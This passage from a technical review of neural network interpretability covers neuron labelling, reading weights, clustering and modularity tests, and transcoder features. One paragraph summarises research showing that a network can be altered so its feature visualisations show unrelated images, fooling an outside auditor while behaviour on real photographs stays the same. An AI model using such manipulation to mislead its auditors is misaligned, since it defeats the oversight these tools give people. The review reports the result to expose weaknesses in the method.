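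For language models, the top examples are pieces of text, and another language model can write the label. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such labels for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model had proposed 20 descriptions for each neuron, and a second model had predicted the neuron's activations from each description. The description that gave the best predictions became the label. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, so each neuron has a label for each sign.

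The winning label can still be poor. One neuron in layer 17 has the automatic label "words indicating qualities or categories" for its positive activations, but when Arora and colleagues read the top examples themselves, they found plural nouns in several languages. They were studying how the model matches verbs to subjects, so the neuron is relevant to their work, but the automatic label doesn't show that.

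### Reading the weights

InceptionV1's car detector takes input from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. A reader who knows the names of these neurons can see from the grids of weights that windows excite the car detector at the top of the grid and wheels excite it at the bottom.

*Visualizing Weights* also shows the same neuron as a single grid of pictures, rather than one grid per input neuron. Each picture is computed from the combined weights of all the input neurons at that position. For the car detector, the pictures show window-like shapes above wheel-like ones. This gives a quick overview but works poorly if the neuron responds to several very different things at the same position.

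The curve detectors share a pattern of weights, rotated to match each detector's preferred orientation, so someone who understands one detector understands most of the family. Each detector has positive weights along its curve, as described earlier, and negative weights from early curve detectors of the opposite orientation.

In a larger example spanning four layers, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, then feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Much of this account depends on the signs of the weights, which Filan's team left out of the graphs they used for clustering.

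### Connecting neurons that are not adjacent

Sometimes the informative connection is between neurons two or more layers apart. *Visualizing Weights* connects such neurons with virtual weights, which it calls "expanded weights". It calculates them by replacing every non-linear operation with the closest linear one, then measuring how the later neuron changes with the earlier one.

One InceptionV1 neuron detects patches whose centre is black and white. Its immediate inputs are several neurons that distinguish black and white from colour, and it is hard to tell from them what the combination does. The expanded weights, which link the neuron to the layer before those inputs, show that the inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

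InceptionV1 also has bottleneck layers, which reduce many channels to a few to save computation. Neurons in these layers are often polysemantic, so skipping the layers makes the weights easier to read. The grids for the curve detectors show expanded weights that skip a bottleneck and ignore one ReLU.

Ignoring a ReLU can give the wrong answer. Suppose neuron H responds to fine texture on the left. Neuron P detects fine texture on the left next to a smooth area on the right, and has a weight of 1 from H. Neuron Q detects the reverse arrangement, and has a weight of −1 from H. A boundary detector adds P and Q, since either arrangement suggests the edge of an object. Its expanded weight from H is

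(1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0

This suggests that H has no effect on the boundary detector, but the detector does respond when H is active, because P becomes active while the ReLU holds Q at zero. *Visualizing Weights* reports this cancellation in real boundary detectors. It suggests instead measuring the effect on a particular image, though the result may not hold for other images, or finding the largest effect any image could produce.

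To deal with the number of connections, *Visualizing Weights* also factorises the weights, expressing many sets of weights as combinations of a few. For six neurons that detect a change from fine to smooth texture, two factors explain much of the pattern, one for fine texture and one for smooth. But the factors can be polysemantic too, and if each neuron has its own set, a reader cannot easily combine them into a picture of the whole network.

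### Branches that specialise

The same tools can reveal structures larger than a circuit. Some networks contain branches, which are parallel sequences of layers that exchange no information until they rejoin. Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that neurons with related functions are often in the same branch.

The earliest example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its designers split the first layers into two branches to train it on two processors. After training, one branch contained detectors for black-and-white edges and the other contained colour detectors. The same split appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, divide the early layers of other networks in two, or train on photographs of places instead of objects.

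InceptionV1 has clear examples in later layers:

| Layer | Neurons in the branch | What gathers there | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 32 of 256 | all 9 detectors of black and white versus colour | less than 1 in 10⁸ |
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | all 30 curve-related neurons | less than 1 in 10²⁰ |

The researchers presumably noticed these categories by looking at the neurons, so the probabilities overstate the evidence somewhat, but they are small enough to leave little doubt that the grouping is real. The cause is less certain. Both branches use five-by-five grids of weights, while the neighbouring branches use smaller ones, and a larger grid might suit curves or colour contrasts. *Branch Specialization* argues that grid size is not the whole explanation, because the two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features. If it were, curves should also gather in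 the mixed3a branch and colour in the mixed3b branch, but they do not.

Voss and colleagues suspected that branches only reveal a structure that ordinary networks already have. To test this, they applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers of an InceptionV1, which have no branches. This technique scores neurons so that those with similar scores tend to connect to similar neurons in the next layer. The scores mainly separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, the same division as in AlexNet's branches. The second division was between neurons for fine patterns and neurons for coarse ones.

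The second result suggested that a network with more than two branches would also divide its neurons by how fine their patterns were. The researchers built a network with four branches in its first layer, and the neurons divided this way. One branch had fine black-and-white patterns, another had coarse colour patterns, and the other two were in between.

This resembles spectral clustering, but here the neurons' names give the division a meaning. The evidence is much weaker in AlexNet's later layers, where there seem to be dozens of small groups. *Branch Specialization* concedes it is hard to be sure these groups are more than patterns in noise.

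### The case for studying single neurons

Olah and colleagues compare this work to the early use of microscopes, when looking closely at small parts changed what biologists studied. They make three claims, which they call speculative. The first is that neural networks are built from features, often single neurons, that people can understand. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If the third claim is true, researchers could build up a catalogue that helps with many models instead of starting again with each one. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four well-known image classifiers, but they call their evidence for this claim anecdotal.

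For a single neuron, they recommend combining several kinds of evidence. A feature visualisation shows what can cause the neuron to respond, and real images show what does in practice. Purpose-made drawings or rotated photographs give a more systematic test of what it detects. The weights into the neuron should compute the proposed feature, and later neurons should use its output in ways that fit that feature. Someone who understands the neuron should also be able to build a replacement by hand.

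Researchers have run all of these tests on the curve detectors. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata hand-sorted more than 800 images from across a neuron's activation range without seeing the activations. The images that activated it strongly were reliably curves of the expected orientation. The neuron also responded to simple drawings of curves, some of which raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above the average. The colour of the drawing made little difference.

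The evidence for weak activations is less clear. The neuron is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata did not see curves in most of the images that excite it weakly. When each image is weighted by how strongly it excites the neuron, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. The researchers attribute much of the remainder to faint curves that Cammarata missed, which they found by checking which earlier neurons had contributed. That explanation is plausible, but it relies on the same kind of picture as the original hypothesis. The researchers also found that tiny changes in a curve's angle or curvature could change the activation greatly.

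Cammarata, Goh and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They used what they had learned to set the weights of a small network by hand, and its curve detectors responded much like the trained ones to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. Few other neurons have been checked as thoroughly. Curves are also unusually convenient to study, because they are easy to draw and the detectors are only a few layers from the input.

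The main difficulty that Olah and colleagues acknowledge is polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings. Pictures can reveal that a neuron is polysemantic, especially if researchers compute several for the same neuron and optimize them to differ from one another. When this was done for the curve detectors, the pictures still showed only curves. But naming all of a polysemantic neuron's meanings does not make its weights any easier to interpret.

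### When the pictures mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's feature visualisations can be almost completely unrelated to how it processes photographs. They took one neuron that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the artificial images that appear during feature visualisation. The classifier controls which of the two neurons a new neuron copies. For a photograph, it pushes the doughnut signal below zero, where the ReLU removes it, leaving only the feather signal. For an artificial image, it removes the feather signal instead. The new neuron therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

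They did this for every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, and its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needed no classifier, added units that stay inactive on natural images but respond to the unusually high activations that feature visualisation produces. With this method, all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

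These manipulations require access to the network and an intention to deceive. They matter if an outside auditor relies on the pictures, but they do not show that pictures from ordinary networks are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If the picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The pictures scored about 0 for the first two-thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third.

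This is a serious problem for pictures of neurons in the last layer, but it is weaker evidence against the pictures of curve detectors, which are much closer to the input and have passed other tests.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. A feature visualisation shows where a neuron's activation is highest, which says little about its activation elsewhere. The three-pixel network illustrates the problem. Compare its output with a different neuron:

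original output = max(0, left − middle) + max(0, right − middle)
different neuron = 2 × max(0, left + right − middle − 1)

Both reach their maximum of 2 when the outer pixels are bright and the middle one is dark, so a perfect feature visualisation produces the same picture for both. But the first responds to either outer pixel, while the second responds only when both are bright. If only the left pixel is bright, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

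The proof covers neural networks in general. Someone who knows only a function's highest and lowest points cannot guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint. Even knowing that the function is convex (bowl-shaped) is not enough. A picture may still be a good guide to a particular neuron, but a reader needs other evidence to know that it is. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside real images. They add that someone can also manipulate which real images activate a neuron most.

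### When the examples mislead

Top examples can mislead without any manipulation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran four collections of sentences through BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated each neuron most. Each collection suggested a clear name for neuron 221, but the names had nothing in common. In questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

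To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons, 82% of the sets that came from random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), and 14% of the sets chosen at random. The result for neurons therefore doesn't show that they are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them.

The explanation lies largely in the geometry of BERT's activation space. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region of the space, so the most extreme sentences in one collection need not resemble those in another. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to share something. The annotators also contributed to the result. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets.

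Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

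The result for random directions seems to contradict *Network Dissection*, where mixing the neurons made them harder to name, but the two studies looked at different things. The "neurons" in BERT were the 768 numbers in its final representation of a sentence, and people judged the patterns. *Network Dissection* studied channels inside image classifiers and scored them against labelled pixels. In more recent language models, it matters a good deal which numbers are counted as neurons.

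### How few neurons a language model needs

Because of such problems, researchers who study language models have mostly replaced neurons with learned features. Arora and colleagues argue that they did so too soon, because earlier comparisons wrongly used the output of an MLP layer, after a weight matrix has mixed its neurons together. They instead used the activations just before this mixing, where the network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. This gives training a reason to align features with single neurons.

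Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. The score for a circuit is

(preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) ÷ (preference with the full model − preference with nothing)

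A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. Arora and colleagues call this score faithfulness, although it compares only the answers. They also checked that the preference disappeared when they removed the circuit.

Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With an improved way of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect scores, on a par with learned features. The results were similar for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Neurons also have the advantage of requiring no extra training and leaving no part of the activations unexplained.

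So a single task may need few neurons, but those neurons can have many connections. When Arora and colleagues also pruned edges, starting from 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to score above 80%. Even a sparse circuit like this is far too large to read the way people read the car detector.

Its edges are also specific to each input. To calculate them, Arora and colleagues replace the model's non-linear operations with linear ones, as *Visualizing Weights* does, but they fix each operation, including how much attention moves between positions, at its value on that input, so the result is an attribution graph. The 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement are more general, because the ranking averages over many sentences, but they still apply to only one type of sentence.

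The most readable example is a graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they scaled the groups' activations up or down, five of the six changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their names. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

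The "say a capital" neuron kept its role beyond this prompt. Changing its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is some evidence that names can carry over between inputs even when edges do not. But the 23 neurons are a small selection, chosen partly because their labels were easy to understand. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

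## Testing whether clusters of neurons do distinct jobs

The n-cut measures how well a network divides into clusters, but not whether each cluster does a distinct job. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* therefore introduces a test of function. The paper shares five authors with the six-author *Clusterability in Neural Networks*.

### Comparing clusters with random groups

The team started from an idealised modular network, in which each group of neurons carries out one sub-task that the network needs and no other group can do. Removing a group would lower the network's accuracy, a property the team calls importance. The neurons in a group would also respond to related things, which the team calls coherence. A computer can measure both properties without a person looking at the neurons.

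The team divided small networks into 16 clusters and ImageNet models into 32. Early and late layers tend to represent different things, so they then split each cluster by layer. For each of the resulting groups, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and made these measurements on all 20:

- Importance is the accuracy the network loses on test images when the team sets all weights into and out of the group to zero.
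- Coherence with respect to the input is the highest total activation that a single image can produce in the group. The team finds this image by feature visualisation, applied to the whole group instead of one neuron.
- Coherence with respect to class has two measures. One is how decided the network's output is when it receives that image. The other is how unevenly the group's removal affects the classes, calculated as the largest loss of accuracy for any class minus the smallest.

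The total activation uses the absolute value of each neuron's sum before the ReLU cut-off. An image therefore scores well even if it makes half the neurons' sums strongly positive and the other half strongly negative.

The team also clustered a second graph of each network, in which the edge between two neurons depends on how closely their activations rise and fall together across many images. Building this graph requires data, so comparing its clusters with the weight graph's gives an idea of how much a reader loses by using the weights alone.

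### Two ways to combine the results

A network contains many groups, so the team needed to combine their results. One method uses ranks. A group that does more damage than all 19 of its random counterparts gets a *p* of 0.025, a group that does less damage than all of them gets 0.975, and the others are evenly spaced in between. The Fisher statistic for *n* groups is

Fisher statistic = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

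If the clusters were no different from random groups, this would average 0.98. The other method uses sizes. If *x* is the measurement for a group and μ is the average for its random counterparts, then

effect measure = average of 2*x* / (*x* + μ) over all groups

This is 1 when every group equals its random average, and it can't exceed 2.

The two can disagree. Suppose a network has two groups. Removing the first does 1.5 times as much damage as removing an average random group, and more than any of the 19. Removing the second does half as much damage as the average, and less than any of the 19. The results are

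Fisher statistic = (3.69 + 0.03) / 2 = 1.86
effect measure = (1.20 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.93

The Fisher statistic is high because one group is outstanding and the other's poor result barely lowers it. A high value therefore means that clustering has found some unusual groups, but the typical group may be ordinary or worse. The effect measure is below 1 even though the two groups together do exactly average damage, because the formula subtracts more for a shortfall than it adds for an equal excess. A value slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence that clusters matter less than random groups.

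### What the clusters turned out to do

These are the results for clusters computed on the whole network at once:

| Network | Graph | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Activation by one image: Fisher | Activation by one image: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| MLP, MNIST | activations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
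| Small convolutional, MNIST | activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | activations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | activations | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – |

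The team also clustered each layer separately, which gave 20 combinations of network and method for each measurement. In 19 of the 20, significantly more clusters were highly important than chance would produce, but the effect measure for importance was above 1 in only seven. The two results disagree most for the weight clusters of the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, where the effect measure of 0.68 means roughly half the damage of a random group. A cluster picked from these would probably contain neurons the network can easily do without, although a few of the clusters matter a great deal.

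Most clusters were also coherent with respect to the input. The Fisher statistic was significantly high in 15 of 20 combinations, and four of the five exceptions came from the small convolutional networks. The differences were mostly modest. In VGG-16, one image could activate a typical weight cluster about 9% more strongly than a random group.

The clusters showed little sign of coherence with respect to class. The effect measure for uneven damage was below 1 in all 20 combinations, so removing a cluster usually hurt the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. This was true in VGG-16 even though its clusters were more important than random groups. The network's output was also seldom more concentrated on a few classes for a cluster's image than for a random group's. If these clusters have jobs, those jobs mostly serve many classes, so clusters for single classes, such as "dog"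 or "car", are unlikely.

The team found no clear overall difference between the two graphs. Activation clusters did much better on one measurement, activation by a single image in the CIFAR-10 VGG, but this is partly because the method groups neurons that tend to be active together, and those are the neurons one image can excite at once. Weight clusters often passed the same test, which is more informative because no data went into making them.

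Redundancy is a less interesting explanation for the results. A network may contain several near-copies of one neuron, and a clustering algorithm will probably put them together. Such a cluster is coherent, and removing it does damage because all the copies are lost at once, but this is little evidence of how the network divides its work. Dropout encourages copies, so the team also trained VGGs without dropout or an L2 penalty. For the weight clusters, the Fisher statistic for importance fell from 1.50 to 1.27, while the effect measure rose from 0.68 to 1.03. Redundancy is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

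None of these measurements shows what a cluster's job is, and the team presents the test as a way to find groups worth investigating. The example that is easiest to understand is the "halves" task described earlier, in which MLPs add two digits placed side by side. The team made a picture of each first-layer cluster from the correlations between its neurons and the pixels. Almost every cluster favoured one half of the image, more clearly than random groups did. A person would have predicted this division, but it appears in the layer that receives the pixels directly, on a task built from two parts.

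It's also unclear what it means for two neurons to do the same job. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the neurons of small MLPs using several measures of similarity. Some measures count two neurons as similar if the same inputs drive them, and others if they affect the network's output or its errors in the same way. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but the groups produced by the two kinds had little in common. Neurons that respond to the same inputs can therefore have different effects on the network's output or errors, and there may be no single correct way to divide a network into clusters.

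### Above chance is not the same as separable

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, asked more directly whether someone could study one cluster in isolation. For a single layer of weights, they define

*C* = sum of squared weights inside clusters / sum of all squared weights

A weight is inside a cluster if the input neuron and output neuron it connects both belong to that cluster. If *C* is 1, the clusters do not interact in that layer. If the neurons are divided at random into *k* equal clusters, *C* is about 1/*k*.

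In the earlier two-chain example of the n-cut, the second layer has weights of 1 and 1 within the chains and 0.3 between them. That gives a *C* of 2/2.09, or 0.96. Without squaring the weights, it would be 2/2.3, or 0.87. Squaring makes weak links between clusters count for less and strong ones for more.

For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering into two clusters gave a *C* of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters, so about two-fifths of the squared weight ran between the clusters. Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, scored 0.60 with two clusters. With four, it scored 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected from random clusters.

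A clustering method should not do worse than random, so the method may be part of the problem. The published algorithm runs k-means separately on a layer's inputs and outputs, and its description includes no step for matching the two sets of groups. If the implementation also lacks that step, the scores understate how separable these layers are.

These low scores are compatible with the finding that many networks have lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies, because a layer has so many weights that chance produces only a narrow range of scores. Take a layer that joins 256 neurons to 256 others, with normally distributed weights and two equal clusters fixed in advance. Random arrangements of the weights would nearly always give a *C* between 0.49 and 0.51. A score of 0.52 would be strong evidence that training had arranged the weights, even though 48% of the squared weight would still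 run between the clusters.

### Training the clusters apart

Golechha and colleagues then added *C* to the training objective, so that training raised it while reducing the network's errors. They used four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons as the clusters. They chose the blocks arbitrarily because starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave no lasting advantage.

This separated the clusters almost completely. Two passes through the training data raised Pythia-70m's score for four clusters from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition with no loss of accuracy while its clusters became fully separate.

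Golechha and colleagues used two kinds of ablation to find out whether the clusters did distinct jobs. The "on" version sets the activations of all clusters but one to zero, which tests whether the remaining cluster is sufficient for a class. The "off" version sets only that cluster's activations to zero, which tests whether it is necessary.

In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another worked mainly on ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. Clusters in ordinary networks also specialised in particular classes, and using the training method to separate the weights did not make the clusters any more specialised.

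Language models gave no better results. When Golechha and colleagues trained Google's Gemma on chemistry questions, the clusters did not specialise in types of question, with or without the extra objective. The model with separated clusters also performed worse. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, they separated the clusters and then kept only one of the four active at a time in a single layer. For about 80% of the examples, no single cluster was enough.

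The training did make circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection the network did not need to recognise that class. The remaining circuits had 61% more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the network with separated clusters. This difference is too large to come only from the connections between clusters, which are the only ones the training objective discourages and by their count make up 0.4% of the parameters. Smaller circuits leave a reader with less to examine, but small size alone does not make a circuit understandable, and Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size only in small image classifiers.

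In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) repeated this kind of training on 100 ImageNet classes. They measured how much information about an image's class they could get from knowing which of four clusters was most active. The score is 0 if this gives no information and 1.39 if the clusters divide the classes perfectly and evenly. Ordinary networks scored 0.036 and networks with separated clusters scored 0.049, so there was also almost no benefit on this test.

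Their own method leaves the weights alone and, for each image, passes on activations only from the most active cluster. Training encourages one cluster to be clearly the most active on each image, and each cluster to be the most active equally often overall. It does not use the class labels to choose the cluster. These networks scored 0.649, and their accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary networks. Classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a cluster about three times as often as expected by chance.

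Competition shows a smaller advantage when clusters are tested by ablation. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the cluster that most often had the strongest response to it, then removed that cluster. With competition, removing a cluster in the second of three fully connected layers reduced accuracy by 11.0 percentage points more for the cluster's own classes than for the others. The difference was 10.6 points in an ordinary network divided into arbitrary blocks. Competition clearly increased the difference only in the third layer, where it was 18.2 points, against 6.8 in the ordinary network. An arbitrary block of neurons will usually matter more for the classes that activate it most, so an ablation result means little without the same test on an ordinary network.

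### When separate wiring leads to separate jobs

Nobody knows how a network ought to divide its work on real images, so Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, designed a task where this is known. Their network has two modules, each with 25 fully connected neurons, and each module receives a different handwritten digit. The network has to name one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and one is even. An efficient network could have each module recognise its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit is odd or even, which takes a single bit.

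Béna and Goodman controlled the fraction *p* of the 625 possible connections that exist in each direction between the modules. For this network, the modularity score from network science is

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

It ranges from 0, when every connection exists, to 0.5, when none do. They measured specialisation by trying to read each digit from each module's activations, by ablating modules, and by checking which digit a module's activations followed when the other digit stayed the same.

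Specialisation was weak on all three measures even when *Q* was above 0.4, which researchers normally regard as very modular, and it rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum. A *Q* of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 connections in each direction between the modules, far more than are needed to carry a single bit, so each module can easily receive information about the other's digit.

At that level, only 10% of the network's connections run between the modules. In the MLPs trained on MNIST, about 70% of a typical cluster's edge weight led outside it, even with dropout and pruning. Those networks had 12 clusters instead of two, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that ordinary clusters are far too connected to each other for their wiring alone to force them into distinct jobs.

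The modules specialised more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules began to specialise when neither was large enough to recognise both digits alone. They did not specialise if the two digits were often the same, because either digit was a good predictor of the other. They specialised more if the inputs were letters from two separate sets.

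A module's job could also change while the network was running. In networks with many connections between the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules started to communicate, so a single label for a cluster would be accurate only for the early steps.

These networks are tiny, and the measures detect only one kind of specialisation. In some versions, one module made nearly all the decisions using information from the other. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a division of labour too, but testing which module has information about which digit does not detect it.

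### Jobs that do not belong to whole neurons

As Saha and colleagues found with the tanh networks described earlier, a network can divide its work even if no single neuron specialises. They score a division by removing each of its two parts in turn and calculating

score = smaller intended damage − larger unintended damage

with negative results counted as zero. If removing part A costs 60 percentage points on task 1 and 10 on task 2, while removing part B costs 50 on task 2 and 5 on task 1, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The score is high only if both removals are selective.

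The two tasks compared were responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In tanh networks, assigning neurons to parts by how much their activations varied during each task gave a score of 0.00. Allowing the parts to be perpendicular directions raised the score to 0.37, and dropping the perpendicular requirement gave the 0.47 reported earlier.

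In softplus networks, the search limited to perpendicular directions scored 0.73 and the unrestricted search scored 0.70. The unrestricted search includes every perpendicular option, so its best possible score must be at least as high. It evidently missed a better division, and the true maximum may be higher than any of these figures.

Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in Swin-Base, an image transformer, when they separated what a picture shows from its artistic style. An image's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the part of the activations found for style as in the part found for content. They shared its content 5 times as often in the content part as in the style part. When each part had to consist of whole neurons, both ratios were close to 1. Saha and colleagues did not ablate these parts, so the result shows that the information can be separated, but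 not that the network uses the two parts separately.

So one possible reason clusters of neurons do poorly in tests of function is that the graph has the wrong nodes. But the method can't replace clustering, because the researcher has to name the two functions in advance and supply examples of each.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, group individual weights instead of neurons. They trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to apply five rules to a pair of binary inputs, *a* and *b*. The rules were *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*), each with its own set of outputs. They then silenced each weight in turn and recorded how much each rule's outputs changed. A rule's module consists of the weights that most affect its outputs, up to a quarter of the weights in each layer. A weight can belong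 to several modules.

They also trained networks with an L1 penalty. They measured specialisation with a score that rises as each weight's influence concentrates on one rule. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score over 30 runs was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first hidden layer remained much less specialised, which makes sense if the rules share the early steps. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them, produced larger and less specialised modules.

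In the clustering results, by contrast, MLPs with an L1 penalty failed the shuffle test. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that a poor n-cut does not rule out specialised parts.

When Shi and colleagues kept only one rule's module and silenced all the other weights, that rule mostly still worked and the others got worse. Part of that decline is built into the test, because the weights leading to another rule's outputs cannot affect the chosen rule and so never enter its module. Silencing them harms the other rule however the hidden layers are organised, so the specialisation scores for the hidden layers are better evidence.

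In another test, they passed the addition module's output to the multiplication module to compute *a*(*a* + *b*), without retraining. With strong L1 penalties, the result was at least as accurate as the full network's answer. This confirms that each module can apply its rule to new inputs, although one could chain the full network's outputs in the same way.

### What ablation can get wrong

Most of the evidence in these studies comes from ablation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a classic computer chip. The chip's designers had planned every connection, so the correct explanation was already available. In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time in a simulation of the chip and checked which of three video games would still start.

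Removing some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors perform simple operations, like part of an addition, that are not specific to any game. Someone judging by ablation alone would call them Donkey Kong transistors, because that game happened to depend on them in the test and the others did not.

The same thing can happen in the three-pixel network. Suppose only the right pixel is bright in every cat picture, and only the left one in every dog picture. Setting neuron B to zero changes the output for all the cats and none of the dogs, so B would look like a cat neuron. Comparing it with other neurons would not reveal the mistake, because neuron A affects the output only for the dogs. But B's weights show that it computes the right pixel minus the middle one, and a dog picture with a bright right pixel would activate it just as strongly.

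## Graphs of learned features and their misleading weights

In language models, researchers who want better nodes than whole neurons mostly use learned features, which they find with a separately trained tool. These features are often easier to name than neurons, but the weights between them can be misleading because some of the largest connect unrelated features.

### New nodes from a transcoder

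An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. It shows which concepts are present at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer turns earlier features into later ones. To find that out, a researcher has to trace the effect through many neurons, and the result holds only for the input they used.

A transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP layer itself. It takes the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, of which only a few are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each unit is a feature with an input direction and an output direction:

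activation = max(0, input direction · x + bias)

transcoder output = sum of (activation × output direction) over all features + a constant

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the MLP layer. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training minimises

squared error in the output + λ × sum of the activations

The second term keeps most features inactive. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse imitation.

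To compare the two tools, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the top examples for 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features, in shuffled order, without knowing which tool each feature came from. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Top examples can suggest patterns that don't hold on other text, as the experiments with BERT showed, so the result supports the claim that the two tools are about equally good more strongly than the claim that four-fifths of the features are understandable.

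Some of the learned features used as nodes may differ little from the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", while others combine a few polysemantic neurons into a more specific feature, such as one whose top examples contain only the word "red".

A transcoder also has to be trained on the network's activations over a large amount of text. A graph of its features therefore depends on that data, even if every edge is computed by multiplying weights.

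### From two directions to one weight

Features in different layers interact through the residual stream. An earlier feature adds its output direction to the stream, scaled by its activation, and a later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its own input direction. The effect of one on the other is

contribution = activation of earlier feature × (its output direction · later feature's input direction)

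The part in brackets is the virtual weight. If it is 0.5 and the earlier feature's activation is 4, the later feature receives 0.5 × 4 = 2. An attribution graph shows this product, while a weight graph shows only the virtual weight.

The same calculation works for tokens, which enter the model as lists of numbers called embeddings. One feature in GPT-2 small had its largest weights for the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

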